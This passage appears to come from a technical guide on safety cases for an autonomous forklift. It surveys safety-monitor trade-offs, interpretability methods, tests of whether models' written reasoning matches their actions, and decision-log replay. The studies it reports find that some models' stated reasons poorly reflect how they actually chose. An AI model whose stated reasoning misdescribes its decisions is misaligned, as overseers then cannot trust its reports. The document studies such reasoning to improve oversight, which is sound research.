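A module that stops the truck too often also causes problems. The forklift's module makes 72,000 checks an hour. If one check in 100,000 raises a false alarm, the truck makes about seven needless stops in 10 hours and one that prevents an accident. Staff who see seven false alarms for every real one will soon stop taking them seriously. In Terrosi and colleagues' simulation, the monitor raised a false alarm in about 0.4–1% of time steps. At ten steps a second, even 0.5% is an average of three false alarms a minute.

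Needless stops can also be dangerous, since a truck that brakes hard may lose its load or be hit from behind. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists overzealous safety modules among the things that can defeat a safety case and recommends analysing their effect on the wider system. The opposite mistake is to suppress the module's interventions, as Uber did with hard braking in test cars to avoid false alarms. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) measures this trade-off with three quantities: how much safety the monitor adds, how much hazard remains despite it, and how much it reduces performance. To estimate them for the forklift, reviewers have to mark each recorded intervention as necessary, needless or unclear. A simulation that starts from the recorded situation and carries out the planner's proposal can help them decide.

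Modules can also interfere with each other. Suppose a stability module limits braking to 1 m/s² when the forklift carries a tall load, so that the load doesn't topple, but the stopping module still calculates stopping distance using 1.5 m/s². The stopping module commands braking when the truck is 1.8 metres from the pallet, the stability module reduces the braking, and the truck hits the pallet at about 1.1 m/s. Each module has met its specification. Investigators can find the cause in the record only if it contains the command before and after each module, in order, with the assumptions each module used. The fix is to give the stopping module the lower braking figure whenever the load is tall.

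A filter can have a similar internal conflict when no command satisfies all its constraints. Jäger and colleagues warn that its safety guarantee may then be lost. The record should have an explicit entry for "no permitted command found", and the specification should state what the truck does next. The theorem by Wan and colleagues assumes a single gate, so it also doesn't cover systems with several gates on separate routes to the machinery.

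Finally, the fallback may be unsafe where the truck uses it. A controlled stop works well in an empty aisle but not in front of a fire exit, or at a crossing with another truck close behind. Handing control to a person doesn't always solve this. Adelard expects people to be the usual backup, but a supervisor at the other end of the warehouse needs time to reach the truck.

The record should therefore continue after the truck stops, until the planner or a person takes over, and include where the truck stood, for how long, and what came near it. If 40 of 200 stops end at the same crossing, engineers might change the fallback so that the truck slowly leaves the crossing before stopping. They would then have to verify the new fallback as thoroughly as the old one, since a truck that keeps moving can hit someone.

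## Explaining the choice of a neural network that stays in control

A safety module can stop the forklift in time without anyone finding out why the planner chose to drive on. After the stop beside the rack, it is still unclear why the planner gave only a 0.08 probability that a person was there. The rack may have hidden too much of the worker, in which case the planner needs more training images of half-hidden people. Or the planner may have learned to recognize people by their yellow vests, and this worker wore a blue jacket. In that case, the training images need more varied clothing.

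A manufacturer that doesn't want to replace the network with a readable decision tree has to explain the choice using the network itself. Engineers can change the input and watch the output, examine the network's internal activity, read the reasons that some newer models generate, or trace the choice back to training examples and earlier events.

### Maps of influential inputs

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a network's output. Engineers can make one for the planner like this:

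1. Run the planner on the stored camera frame and note its score for "carry on".
2. Blur a small patch of the frame and run the planner again.
3. Colour the patch according to how much the score changed.
4. Repeat for every other patch.

A faster method uses the network's gradients to calculate how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly.

Suppose that in another frame, where the planner did slow down, the map highlights the area around a worker in a yellow vest. A planner that recognises people and one that detects vests would produce much the same map, so an engineer could not conclude from it that the planner recognises people.

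Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers had used such maps to explain networks trained by reinforcement learning. In a pool of 90 papers they found 46 claims based on maps, and only three of these came with further experimental evidence. They then tested three readings themselves, by changing the state of a video game and checking whether the map responded as the reading predicted:

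- In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The map lit up around a gap in the bricks, which suggested that the network had learned to aim at gaps. When the researchers moved the gap or mirrored the scene, the highlighting changed, although the gap was still there.
- In Amidar, the player travels along the passages of a board and avoids enemies. The displayed score lit up strongly, as if the network used it as a guide. Altering the score made the network play worse in some cases, but the map stayed nearly the same whether play suffered or not.
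- Enemies in Amidar seemed to light up more when they came close. Measurements found no substantial link between brightness and distance, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on brightness.

All three readings had looked reasonable. The experiments covered one type of network and two simple games, so they don't give a general failure rate, but they show that a map alone shouldn't be treated as an explanation. Part of the difficulty is that blurring or masking pixels creates images the game could never produce, and the network may respond to them differently than it normally would. Masking part of a forklift camera's image could cause the same problem, because the camera never sees a grey square floating in an aisle.

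Some later researchers have avoided the maps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network's internal activity instead, because the maps can depend on subjective interpretation. An assessor can still use a map to get ideas for tests. If it highlights the area around the vest, for example, someone should test the network with a different jacket.

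### Changing one thing in the scene

A counterfactual input is a version of the scene with one meaningful change. Engineers could take the stored frame, recolour the worker's jacket yellow and run the planner again. If the probability of a person rises from 0.08 to 0.9, the colour mattered. If it stays low until they edit out the rack and show the whole worker, the problem was that the rack hid part of the worker.

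The edit has to be realistic, which takes some work. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, removed objects from the camera images of driving models. A vision-language-action model is a network that takes in images and text and produces movements. The models they tested also write a reason for what they do, so the researchers removed whichever object the model had named as important:

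1. Software found the object in every camera view and every frame, and people corrected its outline.
2. An image generator filled the space with a plausible background.
3. The researchers discarded edits that left clues, such as the red glow of a missing car's tail lights.
4. The model ran again on the edited images and produced a new reason and a new path.

Five people compared three object-removal tools. The best one, which also erases shadows and reflections, scored 4.61 out of 5 on average, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others. With the objects gone, the models' written reasons no longer mentioned them, but the models' paths were less consistent. One model had planned to move right around a stopped truck. Without the truck, its written explanation changed to moving left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same.

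*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) cites earlier research in which driving planners hardly reacted to badly corrupted camera images but reacted strongly to a false value for the car's own speed. Engineers should therefore vary the forklift's recorded speed and load as well as its camera images.

If a realistic edit changes the planner's action, an assessor can conclude that the edited feature made a difference in that scene. It is less safe to conclude from an unchanged action that the planner does not use the feature. For example, if the planner can recognise a person by either a vest or a face, removing the vest from a worker who faces the camera does not change the action, even though the planner uses vests. Engineers therefore need to try combinations of changes in many scenes.

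Software can also search for a change to the input that would have led to a different action. Atrey and colleagues mention work by Olson and others, who used an image-generating network to find such changes for Atari games. On the forklift, the search might return a frame in which the worker stands 20 centimetres further into the aisle and the planner slows down. This is easy to understand, but several changes may have the same effect, and the software shows only the one it found.

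### Splitting the value by type of reward

Some learned controllers estimate the total future reward $Q(s,a)$ of each action and take the action with the highest estimate. If the reward has several parts, engineers can train the controller to estimate each part separately:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Here $c$ stands for a type of reward, such as deliveries or collisions. Atrey and colleagues list this technique, called reward decomposition, among the alternatives to maps. For the forklift's choice beside the rack, the estimates might be:

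| Action | Deliveries | Collisions | Wear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on at 2 m/s | 60 | −4 | −6 | 50 |
| Slow to 1 m/s | 51 | −1 | −5 | 45 |
| Difference | 9 | −3 | −1 | 5 |

The planner carried on because it predicted a gain of 9 points from faster delivery and a loss of only 3 from a higher collision risk. A collision estimate of −40 for carrying on would have made it slow down. The supervisor now knows that the planner underestimated the danger. If the collision estimate had been realistic but outweighed by a large delivery reward, the engineers would have needed to change the rewards rather than correct the estimate.

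The split is faithful if the controller chooses by the total, but not if engineers later train a second network to produce plausible-looking parts for a planner that works some other way. Even a faithful split doesn't fully answer the supervisor's question, because it doesn't show why the collision estimate was only −4. But it adds only a few numbers per option to the decision record, so a manufacturer about to train a planner of this type has good reason to include it.

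### Reading a plan from inside the network

When a network processes an input, each of its units produces a number, called an activation. A probe is a simple classifier that engineers train to predict something from these activations, such as whether a person is in the aisle. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the network. To find out whether the network uses that information, engineers edit the activations and see whether its behaviour changes.

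Bush and colleagues used both techniques on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so it pays to plan ahead. The network had learned by trial and error, and nobody had built a planning procedure into it. The researchers suspected that it planned anyway, and tested this in stages:

1. They guessed what a plan might consist of. For each square of the board, the network might store the direction in which it will next push a box off that square, or "never". It might store its own future movements in the same way.
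2. They let the network play 3,000 games, recorded its activations and labelled each square with what actually happened later.
3. They trained probes to predict the labels. Each probe used only the 32 activations belonging to one square in one layer of the network, so it was too simple to work out a plan for itself. It still did far better than a similar probe that used the visible board.
4. They displayed the predictions as arrows on the board. The arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the network sometimes dropped a blocked route and found another. When they made it wait for five moves at the start, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if it was using the time to plan.
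5. They edited the plan. The probe for each label has a direction $w_k$ in the space of activations, and adding it to the activations $g$ of a square, $g' = g + w_k$, pushes the network towards that label.

For the last stage, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They marked the squares of the short route "never" and directed the network towards the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with randomly generated probes.

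| Layer edited | Player's route: real probe | Player's route: random probe | Box's route: real probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure covers 200 levels and averages five probes. Some of the random probes redirected the player quite well, so the box results for the third layer are the most convincing. They are good evidence that the stored plan guides the network's moves.

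In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. The network extends a plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can develop. An engineer can follow this process almost as they would follow an ordinary search program.

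Sokoban is much simpler than a warehouse. The network receives the whole board as input, every move has a predictable result, and the researchers could guess in advance what a plan would look like. A more modest use on the forklift is to train a probe for "person in the aisle" and apply it to the stored frame. If the probe detects no person, the network probably lost the information about the worker early in its processing. If it detects one, the information was there, but the planner did not act on it. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* similarly distinguishes, for driving models, between a hazard that is missing from the network's internal representation and one that is present but does not affect the path. Extra training images may fix the first fault but do little for the second.

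### Robot models that take instructions

Networks for robots are far larger than the Sokoban player. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied five vision-language-action models that control robot arms. They recorded a model's activations while it carried out one task. Then they gave it a different scene and instruction and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones.

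With the model π0.5, the arm followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. The rates were similar for two other models, but only 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA. These rates exclude near ties, which were common in some models. When the researchers repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real arm, the arm switched to the recorded task in all 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It switched in none of 49 trials without the recorded activations, and in one of 48 trials with random edits of the same size.

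They then moved the object 10–15 centimetres from its position during the recording. In all 50 trials with recorded activations, the arm reached for the old position and closed its grip there, even if the spot was empty or held the wrong block. So the activations encoded a target position, not a general idea such as "pick up the block". Without the edit, the arm found the object in its new position. The camera still influenced the arm in normal operation, so an assessor shouldn't conclude that the robot always replays fixed movements.

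Someone who had only the probe results might have wrongly assumed that the robot would obey its instructions. A probe could identify the type of instruction from the late layers of each model with over 99% accuracy, yet the models often failed to follow the instruction when the scene suggested an obvious task. When the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 96.7% of 30 trials.

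An edit that has no effect can also mislead engineers. Grant and colleagues also broke the activations down into features, patterns that people can try to label with concepts such as a movement or an object. Switching off a single feature had no effect on the task in 28–92% of the combinations they tried, depending on the model. This is probably because a network stores the same information in several places. If engineers switch off one "person" feature in the forklift's planner and the truck still slows down, other features may carry the same information.

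Even an accurate description of the activations can omit information the machine needs to work. For π0.5, the researchers averaged the features over the 50 parts of each planned movement. The averaged features still accounted for more than 95% of the variation in the activations, but when the robot ran on activations rebuilt from them, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. An assessor who receives such a description should ask how well the machine works when it runs on activations rebuilt from that description.

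Some edits control behaviour directly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) identifies internal directions linked to speed and direction of movement, and uses them to adjust a robot in real time without retraining. If a similar edit slowed the forklift, it would show that the internal direction affects speed, but not that it is suitable as a safety control, because nobody has shown that it works in every scene.

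### Estimating the effect of an edit

Engineers can use activation patching to find the important parts of a network. They run the network on a normal input and an altered one, then copy the activations of one layer from the normal run into the altered run and see how much the output changes. This takes a separate run for every layer and position, which is slow for a large network.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. For a layer with activations $a$ and an output measure $M$, the estimate is

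$$(a_{\text{normal}} - a_{\text{altered}}) \cdot \nabla_a M$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ is the rate at which the output changes for a tiny change in each activation. The formula is based on the assumption that this rate stays the same over the whole difference in activations. Computing it takes only two forward runs and one backward calculation.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compared these estimates with the effects of real edits in two robot models, using altered instructions, such as ones with "left" and "right" swapped. For GR00T N1.7, the estimates were close to the measured effects, with a correlation of 0.946. For π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, which is practically none. In several layers of π0.5, the estimate for a swapped direction was around zero even though the real effect was large.

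Nobody could have predicted this from the formula, so a manufacturer has to check the estimates against real edits on its own network, and check again after retraining. It can then use the estimates to decide which layers to edit, and include only the results of those edits in the safety case.

### Whether the action matches the stated reason

Some driving and robot models write out their reasoning before they act. Manalu and colleagues give the example "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down". If the forklift's planner wrote "aisle clear, carrying on", the supervisor could read it without training, and it would fit easily into the decision record.

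The reasoning text a model produces may still have little to do with how it chose its action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Gammelli and Pavone, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model decided. A model that learns to write about pedestrians may become better at noticing them, and so drive better, even if what it writes about a particular decision doesn't reflect how it made that decision.

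Engineers can start by checking the design documents to see whether the planner's path depends on its text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes some models that produce both from the same processed images, without using the text to produce the path. Writing out a long argument also takes too much time for real-time driving, so designers may leave it out of the control loop. If the forklift's planner chooses its path without using the text, the text can't be the reason for the action, however sensible it sounds.

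If the text does feed into the path, engineers can check whether the two agree. Manalu and colleagues selected scenes in which a model had written that it would go left or right, and looked at which side its path ended on:

| Model | Test scenes | Path matched the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA | PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
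| Alpamayo-1.5 | PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

For the two Alpamayo models, the text predicted the side about as well as a coin toss would. The test may understate the text's accuracy a little, because some sentences describe small movements within a lane, and on a road that bends right, a car that edges left can still finish to the right of where it started. But for Alpamayo-1.5, the typical end points of "left" and "right" paths were only 1 centimetre apart, so an investigator could learn very little from the stated direction.

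AutoVLA's high score doesn't prove that its text is faithful either, because the model also receives a driving instruction as input. If the instruction is to turn left, the text and the path can agree because both follow from the instruction, even if the text has no influence on the path.

### Whether changing the reason changes the action

To separate agreement from influence, Manalu and colleagues kept the scene and the random seed the same and altered only the text. They measured the average distance between the old path and the new one. Because a network can react to any change of wording, they subtracted the shift produced by a harmless paraphrase. For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. Dividing one by the other gives these percentages:

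| Change to the written reasoning | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 19% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 17% | 8% | 1% | 3% |
| Rewrite it with a different decision | 8% | −1% | 15% | 19% |
| Negate the decision with a fixed template | 1% | 4% | 3% | 18% |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 1% | 1% | 2% | 14% |

The AutoVLA and ORION figures come from DriveLM, and the others from PhysicalAI-AV. A negative value means the paraphrase moved the path more than the change did.

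AutoVLA and ORION depend more on having some text than on what the text means. Only Alpamayo-1.5 reacts consistently to meaning, and even its largest reaction is about a fifth of the effect of losing the cameras. Its stated direction also matched its path less than half the time, so its text has some influence on the path but describes it poorly.

A planner that reacts weakly to false reasoning can still be safe. If somebody inserts "aisle clear" into the reasoning text while the camera shows a worker, the forklift should act on the camera image. But a planner that can act against its reasoning text when it is wrong may also do so when it is right, so an investigator can't assume that the text produced the action.

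In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tried a similar replacement on a single scene. They gave Alpamayo-1.5 several contradictory lines of reasoning, and its path didn't change. This is compatible with the modest average effect in the larger experiment, since the text may matter in only some scenes.

Chembu and colleagues also tested 13 models on which objects in a scene affect the car and what would happen if something changed. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Across the models, this score had almost no correlation with accuracy in predicting the car's path (r = −0.1). Good answers about causes therefore don't show that a planner uses those causes to drive.

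A separate AI model can explain the scene, but its explanations may need substantial correction. Chembu and colleagues had a language model draft the list of causes for each scene, and human reviewers had to correct 46% of the drafts. The model's most common error was to list an object as a cause when it was merely visible.

### When the written reasoning does steer the robot

In some robot models, the written reasoning strongly affects the actions. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) describes an experiment on a robot arm whose model writes its reasoning before each group of movements. Corrupting the instruction lowered the success rate. When the researchers kept the corrupted instruction but inserted the reasoning that belonged to the correct one, the robot recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success. The paper also cites an earlier test that gave GraspVLA, a grasping model,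 mismatched instructions and reasoning. The model carried out the task in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never carried out the task in the instruction.

Engineers therefore need to measure faithfulness on each model. *Fast ECoT* (2025) describes a way to measure it at each reasoning step. Engineers stop the reasoning after step $i$, force the model to produce an action $A_i$, and compare it with the action $A$ that follows the complete reasoning. A large difference means that the later steps matter. If the forklift's planner proposes "carry on" before it has written any reasoning, and still proposes it after every step, the reasoning probably has no effect on the action. *Fast ECoT* reports a low faithfulness score when the robot model had written no reasoning, probably because its developers had built it from an earlier model that acted without reasoning.

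None of these edits can reveal an influence that the text leaves out. To find one, engineers have to change something in the input and see whether the model mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen et al., 2025), cited by Manalu and colleagues, tested language models in this way. Manalu and colleagues also describe driving experiments by Song and colleagues, who trained models with different kinds of information missing. The models still planned well without camera images or written reasoning, but they got worse without certain background information supplied as text. If such a model writes that it is slowing for a pedestrian, it may be leaving out the information that influenced it most.

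Developers can train for faithfulness. Gammelli and Pavone report that their method improved it by 4% over the best existing way of aligning reasoning with action and by 18% over training on path errors alone, with competitive driving performance. These gains are useful but too small to make the text trustworthy without tests. Until a manufacturer has run those tests on its own planner, it should label the sentence "planner's stated reason" in the decision record and keep it separate from the measured inputs and scores.

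### Tracing a choice to training examples

If the forklift's planner failed to recognise a worker in a blue jacket, engineers will want to know which training images caused the failure. The most direct way to test an image's effect is to retrain the planner without that image and run it on the stored frame again. Testing a million images this way would take a million rounds of training, so engineers estimate the effect of removing each image instead.

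Let $L(z)$ be the planner's error on an example $z$. A basic training step on $z$ changes the weights by $-\eta \nabla L(z)$, where $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. The same step changes the error on another example $z'$ by approximately

$$\Delta L(z') \approx -\eta \, \nabla L(z') \cdot \nabla L(z)$$

Engineers take $z'$ to be the stored frame with the correct label, "person". For each training image, they calculate the product using copies of the planner saved at several points during training, and add up the results. A negative total means that the image helped the planner to recognise the worker, and a positive total means that it made recognition harder.

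Suppose the images with the highest positive totals show blue jackets hanging on racks, correctly labelled "no person". The planner may have learned that blue cloth beside a rack isn't a person. To check, the engineers can remove those images, retrain the planner and see whether the 0.08 rises. They should also do a separate retraining with the same number of randomly chosen images removed instead, because any retraining can shift the result a little.

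This check is important because the formula is a linear approximation, like attribution patching, which worked on one robot model but failed on another, π0.5. That failure shows that a plausible gradient formula can give poor results on a real robot model. It doesn't establish that estimates of training influence would also fail on π0.5, because they estimate something different from attribution patching.

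The method also ranks only existing images, so if the manufacturer never photographed anyone in a blue jacket, the engineers have to notice that gap themselves. An assessor can use the ranking to decide which data to inspect, but only the comparison after retraining supports the conclusion that particular images contributed to the fault.

### Tracing a choice to earlier steps

Sometimes the cause of an action occurs minutes or hours earlier. Suppose the warehouse uses an AI agent, a language model that can operate other software, to assign jobs to the trucks, and the agent sends the forklift into an aisle that is closed for repairs. The step that led to this is somewhere in a long history of messages, orders and database replies.

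Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, developed a search method for such histories. They observe that one action can have several sources. When an agent cancels a flight booking, the decision to cancel may come from a company policy, while the booking number comes from the customer's message. The user therefore has to ask a specific question. For the forklift, it might be "Where did the aisle number come from?" The method then works as follows:

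1. The software describes an alternative action without the part in question, such as assigning the job without committing to that aisle.
2. A small, freely available language model compares the real action with the alternative. It doesn't have to be the model that acted.
3. The software uses gradients to calculate how strongly each word in the history affects the comparison.
4. It gives more weight to words related to the question, adds up the results for each step in the history and ranks the steps.
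5. Three small models do this separately. If they disagree about the top step, another language model chooses among their best candidates.

The weight of word $i$ for question $q$ is

$$w_i(q) = a_i(q)\, e^{R(i,q)/\tau}$$

Here $a_i$ is the word's effect on the comparison, $R$ measures how closely the word relates to the question, and $\tau$ controls the balance between the two. When $\tau$ is small, the relation to the question dominates.

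On 1,041 test questions, the system identified the correct source 64.5% of the time and took 7.4 seconds per question. The best commercial model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 60.4% and took 14.1 seconds. Newer models may do better. The system also searches for the steps that link the source to the action, and it got the complete set right for about 30% of the questions.

An error rate of more than a third is too high for an accident report, but the method can still save an investigator time when the history has several hundred steps. Liu and colleagues state that it traces the visible history and does not show what happened inside the model that acted. If it identifies a message containing "aisle 7", the investigator still has to establish that the agent relied on that message. One way is to change the message to "aisle 9", rerun the agent (several times if its answers vary), and see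 where it sends the truck.

### Choosing methods for a safety case

| Method | Faithfulness | Running cost | Use in a safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps of influential inputs | Unreliable without a further test | Many runs per frame, or one gradient calculation | Ideas for tests |
| Changed scenes | Good for the change tested, if it looks realistic | One run per changed scene, plus the editing | Ready, as test evidence |
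| Values split by reward | Good if the controller chooses by their total | A few numbers per option | Ready, if engineers build it in before training |
| Probes alone | Reveal what the network stores, which it may not use | Low once engineers have trained the probe | Leads for an investigation |
| Probes with edits | Strong for one puzzle-solving network, mixed for robot models | Many runs for each version of the network | Supporting evidence |
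| Stated reasons | Varies widely between models | Writing time at every decision | Messages to staff; evidence only after tests on the same model |
| Training examples | Approximate until retraining confirms it | A gradient for every example, then retraining | Checking and repairing the data |
| Earlier steps | Covers the visible history only | About 7 seconds per question | Searching long logs |

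Computing time matters most for methods that must run while the forklift is moving. Its planner has 50 milliseconds per decision, which is enough to store a few extra values but probably not to write a paragraph. The other methods can be run after the event if the manufacturer has kept the original frame and the exact version of the network.

Changed scenes are currently the most useful method for an assessor because they support a testable claim. For example, a safety case might state that the colour of a worker's clothes prevents recognition in fewer than one encounter in 1,000. Engineers take frames from 3,000 separate encounters in which the planner recognised the worker, and change the colour of the clothes. If the planner still recognises every worker, the $3/r$ rule supports the claim at 95% confidence, as long as the encounters and colours resemble those in the customers' warehouses.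 Engineers also need to run some trials with real jackets to check that the planner reacts to edited images as it does to real ones.

For the stop beside the rack, the engineers might start with a map or a probe and then test edited frames. If a yellow jacket raises the probability to 0.9 in this frame and in most similar ones, they have found a fault they can repair. If neither the jacket nor the rack makes a difference, the report should list the cause as unknown, even if the planner's output includes a convincing explanation.

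## Testing whether the trace is true

A decision record can have an entry in every field and still be wrong about why the forklift slowed down. An assessor should therefore test the record before anyone relies on it in a safety case or an investigation. The five steps below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. The assessor should stop if a step fails, because nobody can replay a decision whose inputs are missing.

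| Step | What the assessor does | The forklift passes if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Completeness | Looks up the records for 300 random moments and 300 interventions | Every field has a real value |
| 2. Replay | Runs 3,000 recorded decisions again | Every action matches, except in near ties |
| 3. Counterfactual replay | Removes the stated reason from 60 scenes for each type of reason | The action changes, or a second recorded factor explains why it doesn't |
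| 4. Fault injection | Gives an outside engineer the records of 20 runs with planted faults and 10 without | The engineer identifies at least 18 faults and raises at most one false alarm |
| 5. Integrity | Deletes and alters records, cuts the power and recalculates logged verdicts | The checks expose every change, a power cut loses at most one record, and all verdicts agree |

The numbers are illustrative. A manufacturer can choose others but should set them before the test, because it is easy to find reasons afterwards not to count a failure.

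### Completeness

A program can check all 72,000 records an hour for missing cycle numbers and empty fields. People are needed to judge whether the entries make sense, so that part of the test uses a sample. If a fraction $p$ of the records has a gap, the probability that $n$ randomly chosen records are all complete is

$$P(\text{no gap in } n \text{ records}) = (1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $n = 300$, this is 0.049. A sample of 300 records without a gap therefore supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1% of records have one. If the assessor finds one gap, supporting the same claim takes about 473 records in total, with no second gap. The assessor is not allowed to draw fresh samples until one passes, because at a true gap rate of 1%, ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one clean sample.

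The assessor should choose random moments of driving and then look for the matching records in the log. The moments can come from the wheel counter or the warehouse's cameras. Sampling from the log itself would not reveal records that the truck failed to write.

Rare events should be sampled separately. Suppose the safety module intervenes once in 10 hours and each stop lasts 30 cycles. Then only one record in 24,000 comes from an intervention, and a random sample of 300 records has about a 1% chance of including any. Investigators will want these records, and they are the most likely to have gaps because the computer is busiest in a crowded aisle. Twenty trucks would each need to drive for about 150 hours to produce a separate sample of 300 interventions. For rarer events, such as emergency stops, the assessor can check every record and stage more events.

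A field can also contain a value that doesn't record what happened. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes tests of software agents in which the test program sometimes couldn't find a decision in an agent's answer and entered the last option on the list instead, such as "investigate". The records don't show which entries were filled in this way. The program also rewrote the logs of cases in which the agent's decision had varied, leaving the lists of tool outputs empty. A forklift's record needs a distinct entry for "no value available", and the assessor should trigger that entry at least once, for example by unplugging a camera.

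The sample should also come from one software version, because a result from a mix of versions might not hold for any one of them. In *A Semantic Autonomy Framework for VLM-Integrated Indoor Mobile Robots* (2026), one session of 85 logged decisions turned out to contain 63 from one version and 22 from the next.

### Replay

For the second step, engineers replay recorded decisions. The truck normally keeps raw sensor data only around notable events, so the test truck needs enough extra storage to keep all of it for a few days. If 3,000 randomly chosen decisions replay without an unexplained difference, the $3/r$ rule supports a mismatch rate below one in 1,000.

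The assessor should check whether the network ran during the replay. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) presents a system for software agents that stores each answer from the language model and reuses it in the replay. This is a good test of the surrounding program, and a strict mode stops at the first event that differs from the log, which exposes hidden dependencies on the clock. It doesn't test the model, because the replay reuses the stored answers instead of running the model again. *EmbodiedIntentBench* (2026), a benchmark for mobile robots, has a similar limit. Its checks confirm that replays are consistent with the recorded data, but they don't independently reproduce the neural network's outputs.

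If the network does run, it may not produce exactly the same numbers twice. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. If a computer keeps three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A large network computes millions of sums. Most such networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), which split each sum into parts and compute them in parallel, and different GPU models split the sums differently.

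Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that language models give varying answers to the same prompt mainly because servers process several users' requests together, and the software splits the sums differently for small and large batches. Engineers often assume the cause is that parts of the calculation finish in an unpredictable order, but the same multiplication on the same GPU gives identical results every time. The lab gave a language model the same prompt 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words), after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Ten forklifts that share a server would have this problem, but a forklift that processes one camera frame at a time on its own computer avoids it.

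Timing can make a bigger difference, because it can change which input a component uses. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that issues a command every 20 milliseconds, based on the latest objects from a detector. When the detector runs slightly late, the planner uses objects from the second image instead of the third. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (Teper, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how often message order changes in a benchmark modelled on a self-driving system. The benchmark's planner receives six types of message, which form 15 pairs. For 12 pairs, the share of cases in which a given message came first varied by more than ten percentage points over 20 runs with the same workload. The usual order reversed for three of those 12.

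The frame number in the forklift's record solves much of this, because engineers can supply exactly the frame that the planner used. If the planner remembers earlier frames, they must also load its stored internal state or start the replay from its last restart.

The recorded random number lets a replay reproduce the choices of a planner that chooses at random, but the replay can still fail because of an input that nobody thought to record. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that one model's standard prompt included the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of the prompts produced different outputs on different GPUs, which looked like a hardware effect until they held the date constant.

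### The price of identical outputs

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by adding up the numbers in the same order for every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version that also accepts a seed, the starting value for random choices, with each request. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead fill each batch up to a fixed size with dummy entries while a model writes its answer, so the fast standard software always splits the sums in the same way. Cooper and colleagues fix the order across GPU models as well.

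| Method | Result | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | 1,000 identical answers instead of 80 different ones | 42 seconds for a test workload, up from 26 |
| LMSYS | One output in each test, where there had been up to 18 | 34% slower on average |
| Zhao and colleagues | Same output whatever else is in the batch | 32.6 ms per step, against 19.4 ms for standard software and 88.4 ms for fixed-order sums |
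| Cooper and colleagues | Most of the network's arithmetic identical on three GPU generations | 1.17–3.1 times as fast as the best earlier method |

The methods offer different guarantees. *OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes determinism (the same result every time on the same machine) from reproducibility (a bit-identical result on different hardware). Zhao and colleagues promise only determinism. An assessor needs reproducibility to replay a decision on an office computer, so using a spare computer of the type fitted to the truck is simpler.

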